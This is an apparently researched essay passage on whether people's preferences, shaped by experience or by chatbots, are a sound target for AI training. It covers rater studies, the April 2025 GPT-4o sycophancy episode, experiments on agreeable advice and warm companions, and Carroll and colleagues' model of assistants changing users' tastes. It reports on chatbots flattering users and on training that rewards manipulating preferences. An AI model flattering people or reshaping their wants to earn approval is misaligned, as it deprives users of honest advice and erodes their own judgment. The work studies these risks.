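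The InstructGPT contractors ranked only answers that models had written, and even an expert can't choose an answer she doesn't see. If every model explains inflation badly, a professor of economics can pick the least bad explanation, but her choice gives no information about the good one she would have written herself. Her ranking of the explanations she saw may still be sound, so this isn't an adaptive preference either.

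It could become one if the missing answers changed what she wanted. After a year of reading chatbots' clumsy jokes, a rater may, much like the fox, stop hoping for a funny one and come to prefer answers that don't try to be funny. A related problem, which also affected the dialysis patients' mood scores, is that her standards may fall, so that she gives seven out of seven to the best joke she has seen all year. Rankings offer some protection against this because she can say which of two jokes is funnier without deciding what deserves a seven.

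Raters may also have formed their taste on earlier AI writing. A rater who reads mostly chatbot prose may come to think that a good answer has three bullet points and an encouraging last line. Her preference would then be endogenous, but it would be adaptive only if other kinds of writing were unavailable to her, and most raters can still read books. Researchers could test this conjecture by asking people to rank the same pairs of answers before and after several months of heavy chatbot use, and again after several months without it.

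### Lay readers and trained writers

Literary writing is a useful test of how much experience matters, because there is no answer key and some people have spent years learning to judge it. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published two experiments comparing poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, with imitations by ChatGPT. For each poet, they used five real poems and the first five imitations ChatGPT produced. Readers did slightly worse than chance at telling which were which. Other readers rated the poems for qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality, and tended to rate the imitations higher.

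*ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) reports that 90.4% of the participants in Porter and Machery's study read poetry a few times a year or less, and 66.8% were not at all familiar with the poet whose work they saw. Porter and Machery thought that people liked the AI imitations partly because they were easier to understand. When participants explained their guesses about who wrote the poems, they complained more often that the human poems didn't make sense than that the imitations didn't.

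Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, agrees with that explanation but thinks the imitations are very bad. He shows that a simple rule would have correctly identified about 88% of both the real poems and the imitations. The rule labels a poem as ChatGPT's if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line verses with one of two common rhyme schemes. He expects readers would have done very well if they had first seen five labelled examples of each kind. If so, they misjudged authorship because of inexperience, which would disappear about as quickly as that of Dawkins's hens.

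People who recognise a ChatGPT poem may still like it just as much, though. A poetry professor quoted in the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?* suggests that the preference may simply be taste, and even Davis accepts that people may reasonably prefer a cheerful, shallow poem to a difficult one. He adds that most of the ten poets weren't writing for a mass audience, so readers might have liked Kipling or Dorothy Parker better. The study had no expert group. Participants who reported more experience did no better, but so few participants read poetry often that the comparison may have missed a real difference.

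Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared the judgments of 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing with those of 516 college-educated general readers. The writers and three chatbots wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Both groups then saw pairs of passages, one by a person and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. They chose the one they thought was better written or closer to the author's style.

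The researchers first gave the chatbots the same instructions and sample passages as the human writers. They later fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The results below are odds ratios, where a number above 1 is in the AI's favour.

| Readers and question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author | Share choosing the fine-tuned AI |
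|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |

The ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them because each one divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. They imply that the trained writers judged the AI passage better written about 27% of the time before fine-tuning, compared with about 57% for the general readers.

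If a developer had collected one such judgement from each of the 544 readers, the AI passages would have won about 56% of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to those judgements would have given higher scores to the AI passages, which the trained readers firmly rejected, much as in the invented example.

The trained writers also agreed with each other far more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the writers scored 0.41 on quality before fine-tuning and the general readers scored 0.08. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected general readers to have more varied tastes. One general reader's choice is therefore a poor guide to what another will like, which is a problem if most comparisons have only one rater.

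The trained writers had written the human passages themselves, although nobody judged their own, and many of them probably shared ideas about good prose. But simple loyalty to their colleagues can't explain why they preferred the AI's passages after it was fine-tuned. Before fine-tuning, the more confidently a detection program classed a passage as AI writing, the less likely they were to choose it, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of this effect. After fine-tuning, the program flagged only 3% of the AI passages, down from 97%, and clichés no longer made a measurable difference.

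The two groups disagreed about one kind of AI writing and broadly agreed about another. Where they disagreed, the trained writers seem to have been responding to something real in the text. The general readers may have missed it, in which case they might change their minds once someone pointed it out. But if they noticed it and didn't mind, it is harder to say that a chatbot writing for them should avoid it.

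The study also illustrates that raters can't choose answers they never see. If a developer had asked the trained writers to compare only the chatbots' first attempts, the writers could have chosen the passage with the fewest clichés, but not one like those the models wrote after being fine-tuned on the authors' books. Comparing the earlier passages would not have revealed how much readers would like the later ones.

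### Gabriel's objection

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, objected to using people's preferences as the goal for AI before most of this research existed. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considers a system that infers people's preferences from their choices and helps them get what they prefer. He gives three reasons why this could go wrong. People sometimes prefer what harms them, for example because of addiction. Some of their preferences about how others should live are malicious. Preferences are also adaptive. Gabriel quotes Sen's remark that a person who has had few opportunities and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone luckier. A system that acted on such a person's preferences would be using "heavily compromised" data and could help keep her deprived.

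The argument depends on two claims. The first is that deprivation lowers what people ask for, which the studies of Indian villages support, at least for ambitions. The second is that an AI system would make the effect worse. If Jayamma never asked for a man's wage, her assistant might never mention that she could, which would make her even less likely to ask.

Gabriel was discussing revealed preferences, whereas raters state their preferences, usually between answers to somebody else's question. A rater who prefers one summary of a news story to another isn't revealing anything about her own hopes. The objection applies more directly when the question is about what a person may reasonably expect. Ouyang and colleagues give a sample prompt, modelled on real ones, that asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. A rater who has learned to expect little from work may prefer ideas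 for making the best of a dull job, and one who has changed careers happily may prefer ideas for leaving it. If most raters have learned to expect little, the chatbot will learn to recommend putting up with a dull job to people who have better options than the raters had.

Gabriel considers replacing preferences with a person's objective interests, explained partly through Sen's and Nussbaum's work on capabilities. He concludes that this isn't enough, because what is good for one person may be unfair to another. He recommends principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, also proposes an alternative to matching preferences. Written principles such as those in Constitutional AI are a step away from matching preferences, but the people who write them may also have adapted to their circumstances.

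### Ratings as evidence

Developers can reply that they use ratings only as evidence of which answers are good, not as the definition of a good answer. Most of them seem to believe this. Lambert calls the reward signal at best a proxy, and warns that training too hard on it makes the chatbot worse. Ouyang and colleagues also checked their chatbot against other evidence, such as a test of truthfulness.

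But people who treat something as evidence normally ask how reliable it is. Hausman would discount the choice of a rater who was a poor judge of the alternatives. The reward model doesn't do this unless a developer builds it in. The penalty for moving far from the starting model limits the harm from mistaken scores, but it limits the effect of accurate scores equally. Raters may also reward answers that flatter or agree with them, and the chatbot then learns to flatter and agree, a problem known as sycophancy, in the same way that it learns to be clear.

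A second reply is that most ratings concern whether an answer is correct or clear, which people can judge well without unusual experience. This is partly true. When summarising a text or answering questions from it, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters could notice such errors by checking the answer against the text, whatever their tastes.

However, about 57% of the prompts in the InstructGPT comparisons asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% asked for classification or answers to questions. These figures are from 2022 and may not describe what people ask chatbots today. This reply has probably also become weaker since then, because developers can now reward correct answers to maths problems without asking anyone's opinion. Lambert says the preference stage is largely about style and other things that are hard to measure.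 These are largely matters of taste, and the trained writers' taste differed sharply from the general readers' on the AI's first attempts.

Developers should clearly hire experts to rate answers about law or medicine, since patients may like an answer that gives the wrong dose. But experts' own experience is narrow too. The doctors who expected disabled people to have poor lives knew very little about living with a spinal injury, although they knew far more than most people about the injuries themselves. A novelist who has trained herself to dislike clichés may be unable to enjoy a birthday poem that would delight the person who asked for it. If 28 people who attended similar programmes agree with each other, this may be partly because they had similar teachers.

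Mill's test requires a judge who knows both options and can still enjoy both, and an expert may not meet either condition. A developer who wants to know which style of answer suits ordinary users could have several hundred of them use each style for a month, in random order, and then ask which they want to keep. This would take more than a few seconds of a rater's time, but the answers would come from people who had used both styles.

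## GPT-4o and assistants that change what users want

In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' ratings a new role in training GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the resulting model within days because it had become sycophantic. Daily users can judge the answers to their own questions, so their ratings ought to be better evidence than those of paid raters. But a chatbot that people talk to every day may also change what they want from it, which was less of a worry with paid raters.

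### The update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company turned these marks into an extra reward signal for the April update, so training pushed GPT-4o towards the kind of answer users had approved of. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

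OpenAI was already using other reward signals for qualities such as correctness and safety. It believes the thumbs data and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much the thumbs data contributed.

Before the launch, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good, though none of the company's pre-launch tests was designed to detect sycophancy. Some of its expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said that this one felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched it. By Sunday the company could see that this had been a mistake, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version.

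The users may have been right about what they were rating. A man who asks whether to quit his job and gives the answer a thumbs-up knows how the answer made him feel, but he doesn't yet know how quitting will turn out. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, as saying that using thumbs-up data at all is risky. His warning is more convincing for advice about a marriage than for code, because a user can quickly find out whether code runs.

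The flattering version of GPT-4o lasted only a few days, which is too short to show that it changed anyone's tastes. But some people had been using GPT-4o since May 2024 and had much longer to grow attached to it.

### Withdrawal, return and retirement

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers, some of whom had grown attached to it.

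OpenAI (2026) later said these subscribers had told it that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth, and that they needed more time to move some of their work to another model, especially coming up with creative ideas. OpenAI said it had used this feedback in designing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose a "Friendly" tone and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. In the same post, dated January 29, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT that day, though its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says developers can still use it.

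The 0.1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If it is a share of all ChatGPT users, it includes people on the free plan, who could not choose GPT-4o, so their not using it doesn't show whether they preferred it. The figure also doesn't measure how much the remaining users valued the model. Still, some of the people who protested in August had probably moved to newer models by January, which suggests that they could bear the loss.

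One possible explanation for the protests is that people who talked to a flattering chatbot every day got used to agreement and came to need it. If so, their distress in August shows how hard it was to give up GPT-4o, but not that using it had made them better off. Von Weizsäcker's islanders would likewise hate to lose television whether or not it had improved their evenings.

Alternatively, GPT-4o may have been good for these people, and its critics may have discounted the benefit. A novelist who wants twenty unusual plot ideas may work better with a playful, encouraging partner, and she can judge the ideas for herself. A lonely man may find that a warm conversation improves his evening. Most of the critics had presumably never relied on the model like this, so they knew only their own side of the question. If they dismissed the users' reports as a product of flattery because they had already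 decided that the attachment was bad, they also risked the circular reasoning that Barnes objects to in the case of disability.

The dates are weak evidence against the first reading. OpenAI had removed the April update more than three months before the protests, so the protesters were not asking for that version back. But GPT-4o could be agreeable without the update. Researchers who wanted examples of flattering advice for an experiment found them in answers from a November 2024 version.

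### What agreeable advice does

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Eleven AI models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average.

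They then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum. Some read GPT-4o's answer siding with the writer, and others read a version the researchers had rewritten to say the writer was in the wrong. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to treat the person's conduct either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

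Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title and added an experiment in which they told some of the 801 participants that the advice came from a person. This did not significantly change the effect of flattery on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The table compares people who received agreeable advice with those who received critical advice.

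| Experiment | Participants | Felt they were in the right | Willing to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, adviser labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, the effects were about one point on a seven-point scale for feeling right and half a point for willingness to make amends, so a single conversation changed what people wanted to do about somebody else. People also rated the agreeable answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to consult the same model again about similar questions.

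A company that trained its chatbot on such ratings would therefore reward answers that made people less willing to apologise. The preference was modest, but training could amplify it, as in the example of the 100 raters.

The live experiment, however, had no neutral adviser. The critical version of GPT-4o had instructions to treat people's conduct as "morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may be due to harsh criticism rather than flattery. Someone criticised for eight rounds might feel more guilty than she should. In the imagined quarrels, the forum had judged that the person was in the wrong, but nobody had judged the real quarrels, and some of those participants may have owed no apology. The researchers also measured only what people intended to do.

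The ratings are more surprising because the comparison was harsh. If a gap of about 0.46 points amounts to 9%, people rated the critical model about 5 out of 7 on average. They evidently didn't need flattery to find an answer useful, so a developer who made a chatbot less agreeable might lose fewer users than it feared.

Participants often described the agreeable model as objective or fair, about as often as others described the critical one that way. Those who said this of the agreeable model failed Hausman's requirement of true beliefs, since they thought its opinion was impartial. If their preference would have weakened once they learnt that the model had instructions to agree with them, it also depended on covert influence in Colburn's sense. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it might have weakened, because people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere, but they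 did not test this.

### Liking a companion less and wanting it more

A single conversation can't show how people's feelings about a chatbot develop. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers wanted to separate liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes he hardly enjoys any more.

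The researchers made five versions of one language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. To vary how companionable the model was, they used a steering vector, a list of numbers that can be added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen a trait in its answers, or subtracted to weaken it. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version and, separately, to a topic, either personal matters or British politics.

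| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 points higher |
| How helpful, whole month | No significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |

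Over the month, people found the warm versions less engaging and the cold versions more engaging. Yet sadness at the end of conversations increased, and it rose faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants had come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The warm versions made this pattern slightly more common, adding about one person for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. Among people who also discussed personal matters, they added about one person for every eleven.

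The warm versions slightly improved people's moods just after each conversation, but this benefit also faded. After a month, the researchers found no effect on emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, or on social health, which combined loneliness and contact with others. The estimate for emotional health was precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. People who had discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics.

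This is the best evidence that an assistant can create a want without doing its user much good. Developers usually ask people to compare answers only once. If they had relied on such ratings here, they would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm versions a few weeks later. But they would have been right that people would find those versions more engaging, which was still true in the twentieth conversation.

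The evidence about wanting is less clear. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. People are also sad when a good friend moves away, so sadness at a loss doesn't show that the thing lost was worthless. The researchers also tried to measure attachment through behaviour, by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye. Forty-four percent did so, but the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average.

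The trial is also weak evidence about the people who protested over GPT-4o. They had chosen that model and often used it for months, whereas participants in the trial talked to whatever version the researchers gave them. An average effect of zero could also hide a benefit to a few lonely people and harm to a few others. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, counts emotional reliance among some heavy users as an observed risk, but treats risks inferred from companies' incentives as hypotheses that need testing.

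Much of the other evidence is correlational. *Characterizing the spiral* cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. The endorsement may have kept people talking, but people absorbed in a delusion may also talk for longer and give a chatbot more to endorse. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* found that students who saw their chatbot as sycophantic were more dependent on it, but this doesn't show that sycophancy caused the dependence.

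Researchers could test the two readings of the GPT-4o protests more directly, because developers can still use the model. They could give former users GPT-4o and a newer model for a month each, in random order and without telling them which they were using, and measure their moods and the quality of their work. If people did better with GPT-4o, that would support those who said it helped them. If they missed it but did no better with it, flattery or habit would become the more likely explanation.

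### A user whose tastes the assistant can change

Such experiments can detect a change in what people want, but a developer also has to decide what to do about it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states this problem mathematically. AI researchers often describe a task as a Markov decision process, in which at each step the AI takes an action, the world moves into a new state, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. The AI's goal is to get the highest total score.

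Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change with the person's state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The AI's actions affect both the next state of the world and the next θ. The AI can therefore raise its total reward either by doing what the person wants or by changing what she wants to something easier to supply.

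Consider a user who talks to an assistant for three turns. At first an honest answer is worth 5 to her and a flattering one is worth 3. After the assistant has flattered her once, her tastes change for good, and honesty is worth 1 and flattery 8. (The numbers are invented.)

| Assistant's behaviour | By her tastes at each turn | By her first tastes | By her later tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
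| Flattering throughout | 3 + 8 + 8 = 19 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 |

If training rewards the assistant for satisfying her at each turn, flattery brings more reward in total, 19 to 15. She dislikes the first flattering answer, but the next two more than make up for it. Training towards the highest total is enough to produce the flattery, even if nobody intends to manipulate her. The flattering assistant has served her badly by the tastes she started with, but superbly by the tastes she ended with.

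Points given under different tastes may not be on the same scale, as with the woman and her video app. The training process adds them up anyway, so it would still produce the flattering assistant.

The result depends on how far ahead the assistant plans. Over one turn, honesty scores 5 and flattery 3, but over two turns, flattery scores 11 and honesty 10. Planning only one turn ahead would therefore protect this user, but not someone who arrived with the later tastes, perhaps from using another chatbot, since she would get flattery from the start. Carroll and colleagues also point out that short-sightedness can itself cause harm. A misleading headline attracts a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that ignores the later loss will choose it.

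### Why not keep the first tastes?

Scoring everything by the user's initial tastes makes honesty the better choice in the example, by 15 to 9, but it can also prevent worthwhile changes in taste. Suppose the same numbers describe a music service, with familiar songs in place of honesty and difficult music in place of flattery. A listener at first gets 5 from a familiar song and 3 from a string quartet. Once she has learnt to follow quartets, she gets 8 from them, and the old songs bore her. A service that scored by her initial tastes would play only familiar songs, so she would never learn to enjoy anything else.

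The numbers in the two cases are identical, so no calculation based on them alone can recommend the quartets and reject the flattery. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Most readers will think that Bob's original preferences should count and his later ones should not, but the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same mathematics.

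Scoring an assistant by the user's initial tastes can also lock in bad ones. If a therapy chatbot learns what a patient wants while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought, it may keep encouraging them after he might have begun to doubt them. This kind of scoring also doesn't guarantee that a user's tastes will stay the same. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so his assistant keeps him writing poetry. Once he becomes a poet he hates it, but the assistant continues to encourage him because it is still scored by his initial tastes.

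### Eight ways to choose whose tastes count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it means for an AI to serve someone whose preferences change. The table shows how each notion applies to the user and the flattering assistant, assuming that her tastes would stay the same without flattery and that giving honest answers is equivalent to the AI doing nothing.

| Notion | How it judges the AI's behaviour | Should the assistant flatter her? |
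|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By her tastes at each turn | Yes, by 19 to 15 |
| Final reward | By the tastes she ends up with | Yes, by 24 to 15 |
| Initial reward | By the tastes she started with | No, by 15 to 9 |
| Natural shifts reward | By the tastes she would have had at each turn without the AI | No, by 15 to 9 |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her tastes at each turn, but the AI may not alter how they develop | No |
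| Myopic reward | By her current tastes, one turn at a time | No, by 5 to 3 |
| Privileged reward | By one set of tastes that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | It must be no worse than doing nothing by any of her possible tastes | No |

Carroll and colleagues say ordinary training on human feedback is similar to final reward because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. If an answer persuades the rater that it is good, it scores as high as an answer that really is good.

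Every "no" in the table also applies to the listener, so she would never hear enough quartets to enjoy them. The two notions that would lead a system to teach her to like quartets would also lead it to flatter the user. Only privileged reward can distinguish the two cases, and only because a designer has already decided which tastes are correct.

Carroll and colleagues also find, from their own examples, that all eight notions either risk causing undesirable influence or are so cautious that the AI can do very little. They conclude that the problem may have no straightforward solution. Their examples are small and invented, so they prove that each notion can fail but don't show how often it would fail with real people. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose tastes count. For example, few pupils object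 when a good music teacher changes what they want.

A pupil may want to become someone who enjoys quartets, but hardly anyone wants to become someone who needs flattery. The model leaves out this part of the difference between the teacher and the flatterer because, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, its reward functions can't directly represent a preference about which preferences to have. The pupil also knows that her teacher is trying to change her taste, while the people who got agreeable advice thought it was objective.

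### Governing how preferences change

*Constructive Alignment*, a proposal presented at a workshop in January 2026, argues that developers should control how AI systems change users' preferences instead of treating those preferences as a fixed target, because people form them partly by using the systems meant to satisfy them. Even asking about a preference can alter it, since people may rank the same options differently when they choose between them than when they rate or price them. On this view, collecting thumbs-up ratings also helps shape users' preferences.

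The proposal divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, goals pursued as a means to something else, longer-term commitments that are part of a person's sense of who she is, and general values such as security or kindness. Someone who has quarrelled with her sister may want to hear that she was right, but also be committed to the relationship and value honesty. Her thumbs-up for a flattering answer expresses the short-term want and may conflict with her other preferences.

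The aim is to regulate how an AI system influences these layers over time. *Constructive Alignment* gives five criteria for an acceptable course of change:

- The person's values stay coherent.
- She endorses the change on reflection.
- Her new preferences rest on accurate beliefs.
- There are limits that protect her from manipulation.
- The change leaves her better able to act when the future is uncertain.

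These criteria can distinguish cases that look the same under the eight notions. The listener who learns to enjoy quartets probably satisfies all five. The flattered user fails the third if she thinks she is getting an impartial opinion, and probably the fifth if she loses the habit of hearing criticism. The people who missed GPT-4o are harder to classify. A subscriber who knew that the model tended to agree with her, and liked its warmth anyway, might well endorse her attachment on reflection and have accurate beliefs about it.

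The user herself is the natural person to apply the criteria, but her judgment may change along with her preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman called Alice who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant satisfies her more by soothing her worries about her health, and she ends up eating fast food without guilt and sincerely approving of the result, which would have horrified her at the start. If the test is whether Alice endorses the change on reflection, it must specify whether she reflects before or after the change.

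The company could decide instead, and it largely does now. After the April update, OpenAI wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". It overruled its users when it withdrew the flattering version, and gave way to them when it brought GPT-4o back in August. Both decisions are defensible. But a company earns more when people keep using its product, so it has a reason to conclude that their attachment is healthy. It also knows much more than outsiders do about how its models affect people.

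*Constructive Alignment* points out that societies already shape preferences deliberately, as when schools teach tolerance or health authorities discourage smoking. These examples give some support to public control, because voters and courts can hold a school or a health authority to account. But smoking is an easy case, since people broadly agree that it is harmful and many smokers wish they could stop. People don't agree in the same way about how warm a chatbot should be, and a government that set the limits might prefer assistants that never encouraged citizens to complain.

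Users could also decide in advance, as the people in the social media experiment did when they limited their own screen time. While calm, a woman might tell her assistant to point out when she is in the wrong, and to wait a day before acting on any request to stop. ChatGPT's settings for warmth and enthusiasm give users some of this control, but they don't commit users to anything if they can be changed in the middle of an argument. A delay would protect her plan from a passing mood while still letting her change her mind. It would work less well for someone who was already used to flattery when she chose her settings, because she might plan to get more of it.

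## Proposals to use the preferences people would have if better informed

Someone who has grown used to flattery may ask her AI assistant for more of it, though she might not if she understood how it affected her. Philosophers have long suggested judging what is good for people by what they would want if they were better informed, and some AI researchers now propose much the same. On this view, a person's good still depends on her own wants, but wants that rest on mistakes don't count.

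John Harsanyi made people's own wants the final criterion of their good, but he thought it absurd that we should owe people as much help with utterly unreasonable wants as with reasonable ones. In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams 1982), he therefore distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in his behaviour, from his true preferences. The latter are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi argued that when we say a man wants something bad for him, we can only mean that it conflicts with his own preferences at some deeper level.

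Harsanyi also excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from his measure of social welfare, even when they are among a person's true preferences. He argued that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. Counting only informed preferences would not have excluded these, since a sadist may know exactly how much he is hurting someone.

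The American philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed the idea further. In 1979 Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he compared to therapy. In 1986 Railton treated the informed self as an adviser. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the ailing Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and on Railton's view that is why clear fluids are good for him.

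Making the informed self an adviser avoids Griffin's objection about caviar. An informed Griffin would know that the real Griffin doesn't enjoy caviar and would recommend something else. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes idealised desires the same way, as what a version of you who knew the relevant facts would advise you to want.

The informed self resembles Mill's competent judge, but it starts from the person's own character, whereas Mill consulted other people, whose tastes might differ from the pig's or the fool's. It also knows every life the person could lead, while Mill's judges had to know only the two pleasures they were comparing. But we can't ask an informed self what it thinks, as we can Mill's judges. We can only guess, and Harsanyi admitted that we often lack reliable information even about people's manifest preferences.

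Factual information would easily correct some mistaken preferences. For example, the healthy people who dreaded dialysis could read the patients' mood scores. But more facts would not change the preference of the former traveller who came to prefer her garden, because she already knows them. Facts might not be enough for the sheltered monk either. He could read everything about gardening and still not know what it would be like for him to spend his days doing it. His informed self would apparently need to know that too in order to advise him.

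### One adviser, many lives

In the mid-1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that nobody could know all this at once. Suppose the monk's adviser learns about the three lives by living them one after another. If he starts with twenty years as a gardener, he can't then find out what it is like to be a monk who has never known anything else, because he remembers gardening. Other experiences, such as a first love, also depend on what came before.

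The order in which the adviser lives the lives may then decide which one he recommends. If, like Elster's labourer, he always prefers the life he has lived most recently, he will recommend whichever comes last. Three lives can come in six orders, none of which is the correct one, and he would recommend each life in two of the six.

Sobel considered a version in which the adviser forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. This keeps the lives from interfering with each other while he lives them, but the problem returns when he has to compare them. He then remembers loving the monastery as a believer and being bored by prayer as a cook, and it isn't clear whose point of view he should use to judge the two memories.

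Rosati goes further, arguing that what a life is like depends on the person's traits, such as shyness, faith or an ear for music, and that some of these traits exclude each other. A better-informed adviser with a definite character will therefore appreciate some lives better than others, while one with no character will find nothing appealing and have no advice to give. Rosati also doubted that ordinary people have reason to care about the wishes of a being so unlike themselves. Sobel added that such a being might see ordinary life as we see life after severe brain damage, and wish its ordinary self dead.

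Defenders can answer the last worry by stipulating that the adviser understands his own position. He would know that ordinary life seems poor to him only because he has so much to lose, and that the person he is advising would experience a modest improvement as a great gain.

Another reply separates what makes something good from how we find out about it. If the good is defined as what a fully informed self would want, the fact that there could be no such self is a serious problem. It matters less if we only want evidence of what is good, because someone who knows three lives fairly well is still a better judge than someone who knows one. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a blog post co-written by crazy88, uses this distinction to defend coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, a proposal for what an advanced AI should aim at. It suggests using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea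 of a parliament, in which many versions of a person, each with different experience, would settle the question together. In a discussion of the post, one reader answered Sobel by saying that no number of voices is too many in itself, and that the only limit is how many a computer can model.

But the parliament's rules affect who wins. If every possible life gets one seat, gardening gets one seat when we count it as a single life, but two when we count growing roses and growing vegetables as different lives. The monk's own preferences don't settle how finely to divide his options. The monk as he is now could choose among his possible advisers, but he would be choosing with the narrow experience that they were supposed to correct.

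Critics also suspect that philosophers idealise people's wants only to make them match what the philosophers already consider good. This is unfair when the idealisation only corrects a factual mistake. If a woman asks for wine and the bottle contains vinegar, telling her so helps her get what she wanted all along. The suspicion is more reasonable when the idealisation would change her tastes.

### Experiences that change the judge

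The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses such changes in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learnt without having it, such as how an unfamiliar fruit tastes. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what the person cares about most. Some experiences are both, and Paul's main example is having a first child.

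Paul also imagines that we could choose to become vampires. Friends who have done so say it is wonderful and they would never go back. They have lived as both humans and vampires, so they meet the first of Mill's conditions. But becoming vampires also gave them a vampire's tastes, and a human who asks their advice may not want to judge her life by those tastes.

A woman who values her solitude and doesn't want children faces the same problem. If her informed self knows what it is like to love her own child, she presumably judges by a mother's standards, under which the lost solitude hardly matters, but if she doesn't know this, she isn't fully informed. More information can't resolve this, because it changes the standard she judges by. Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

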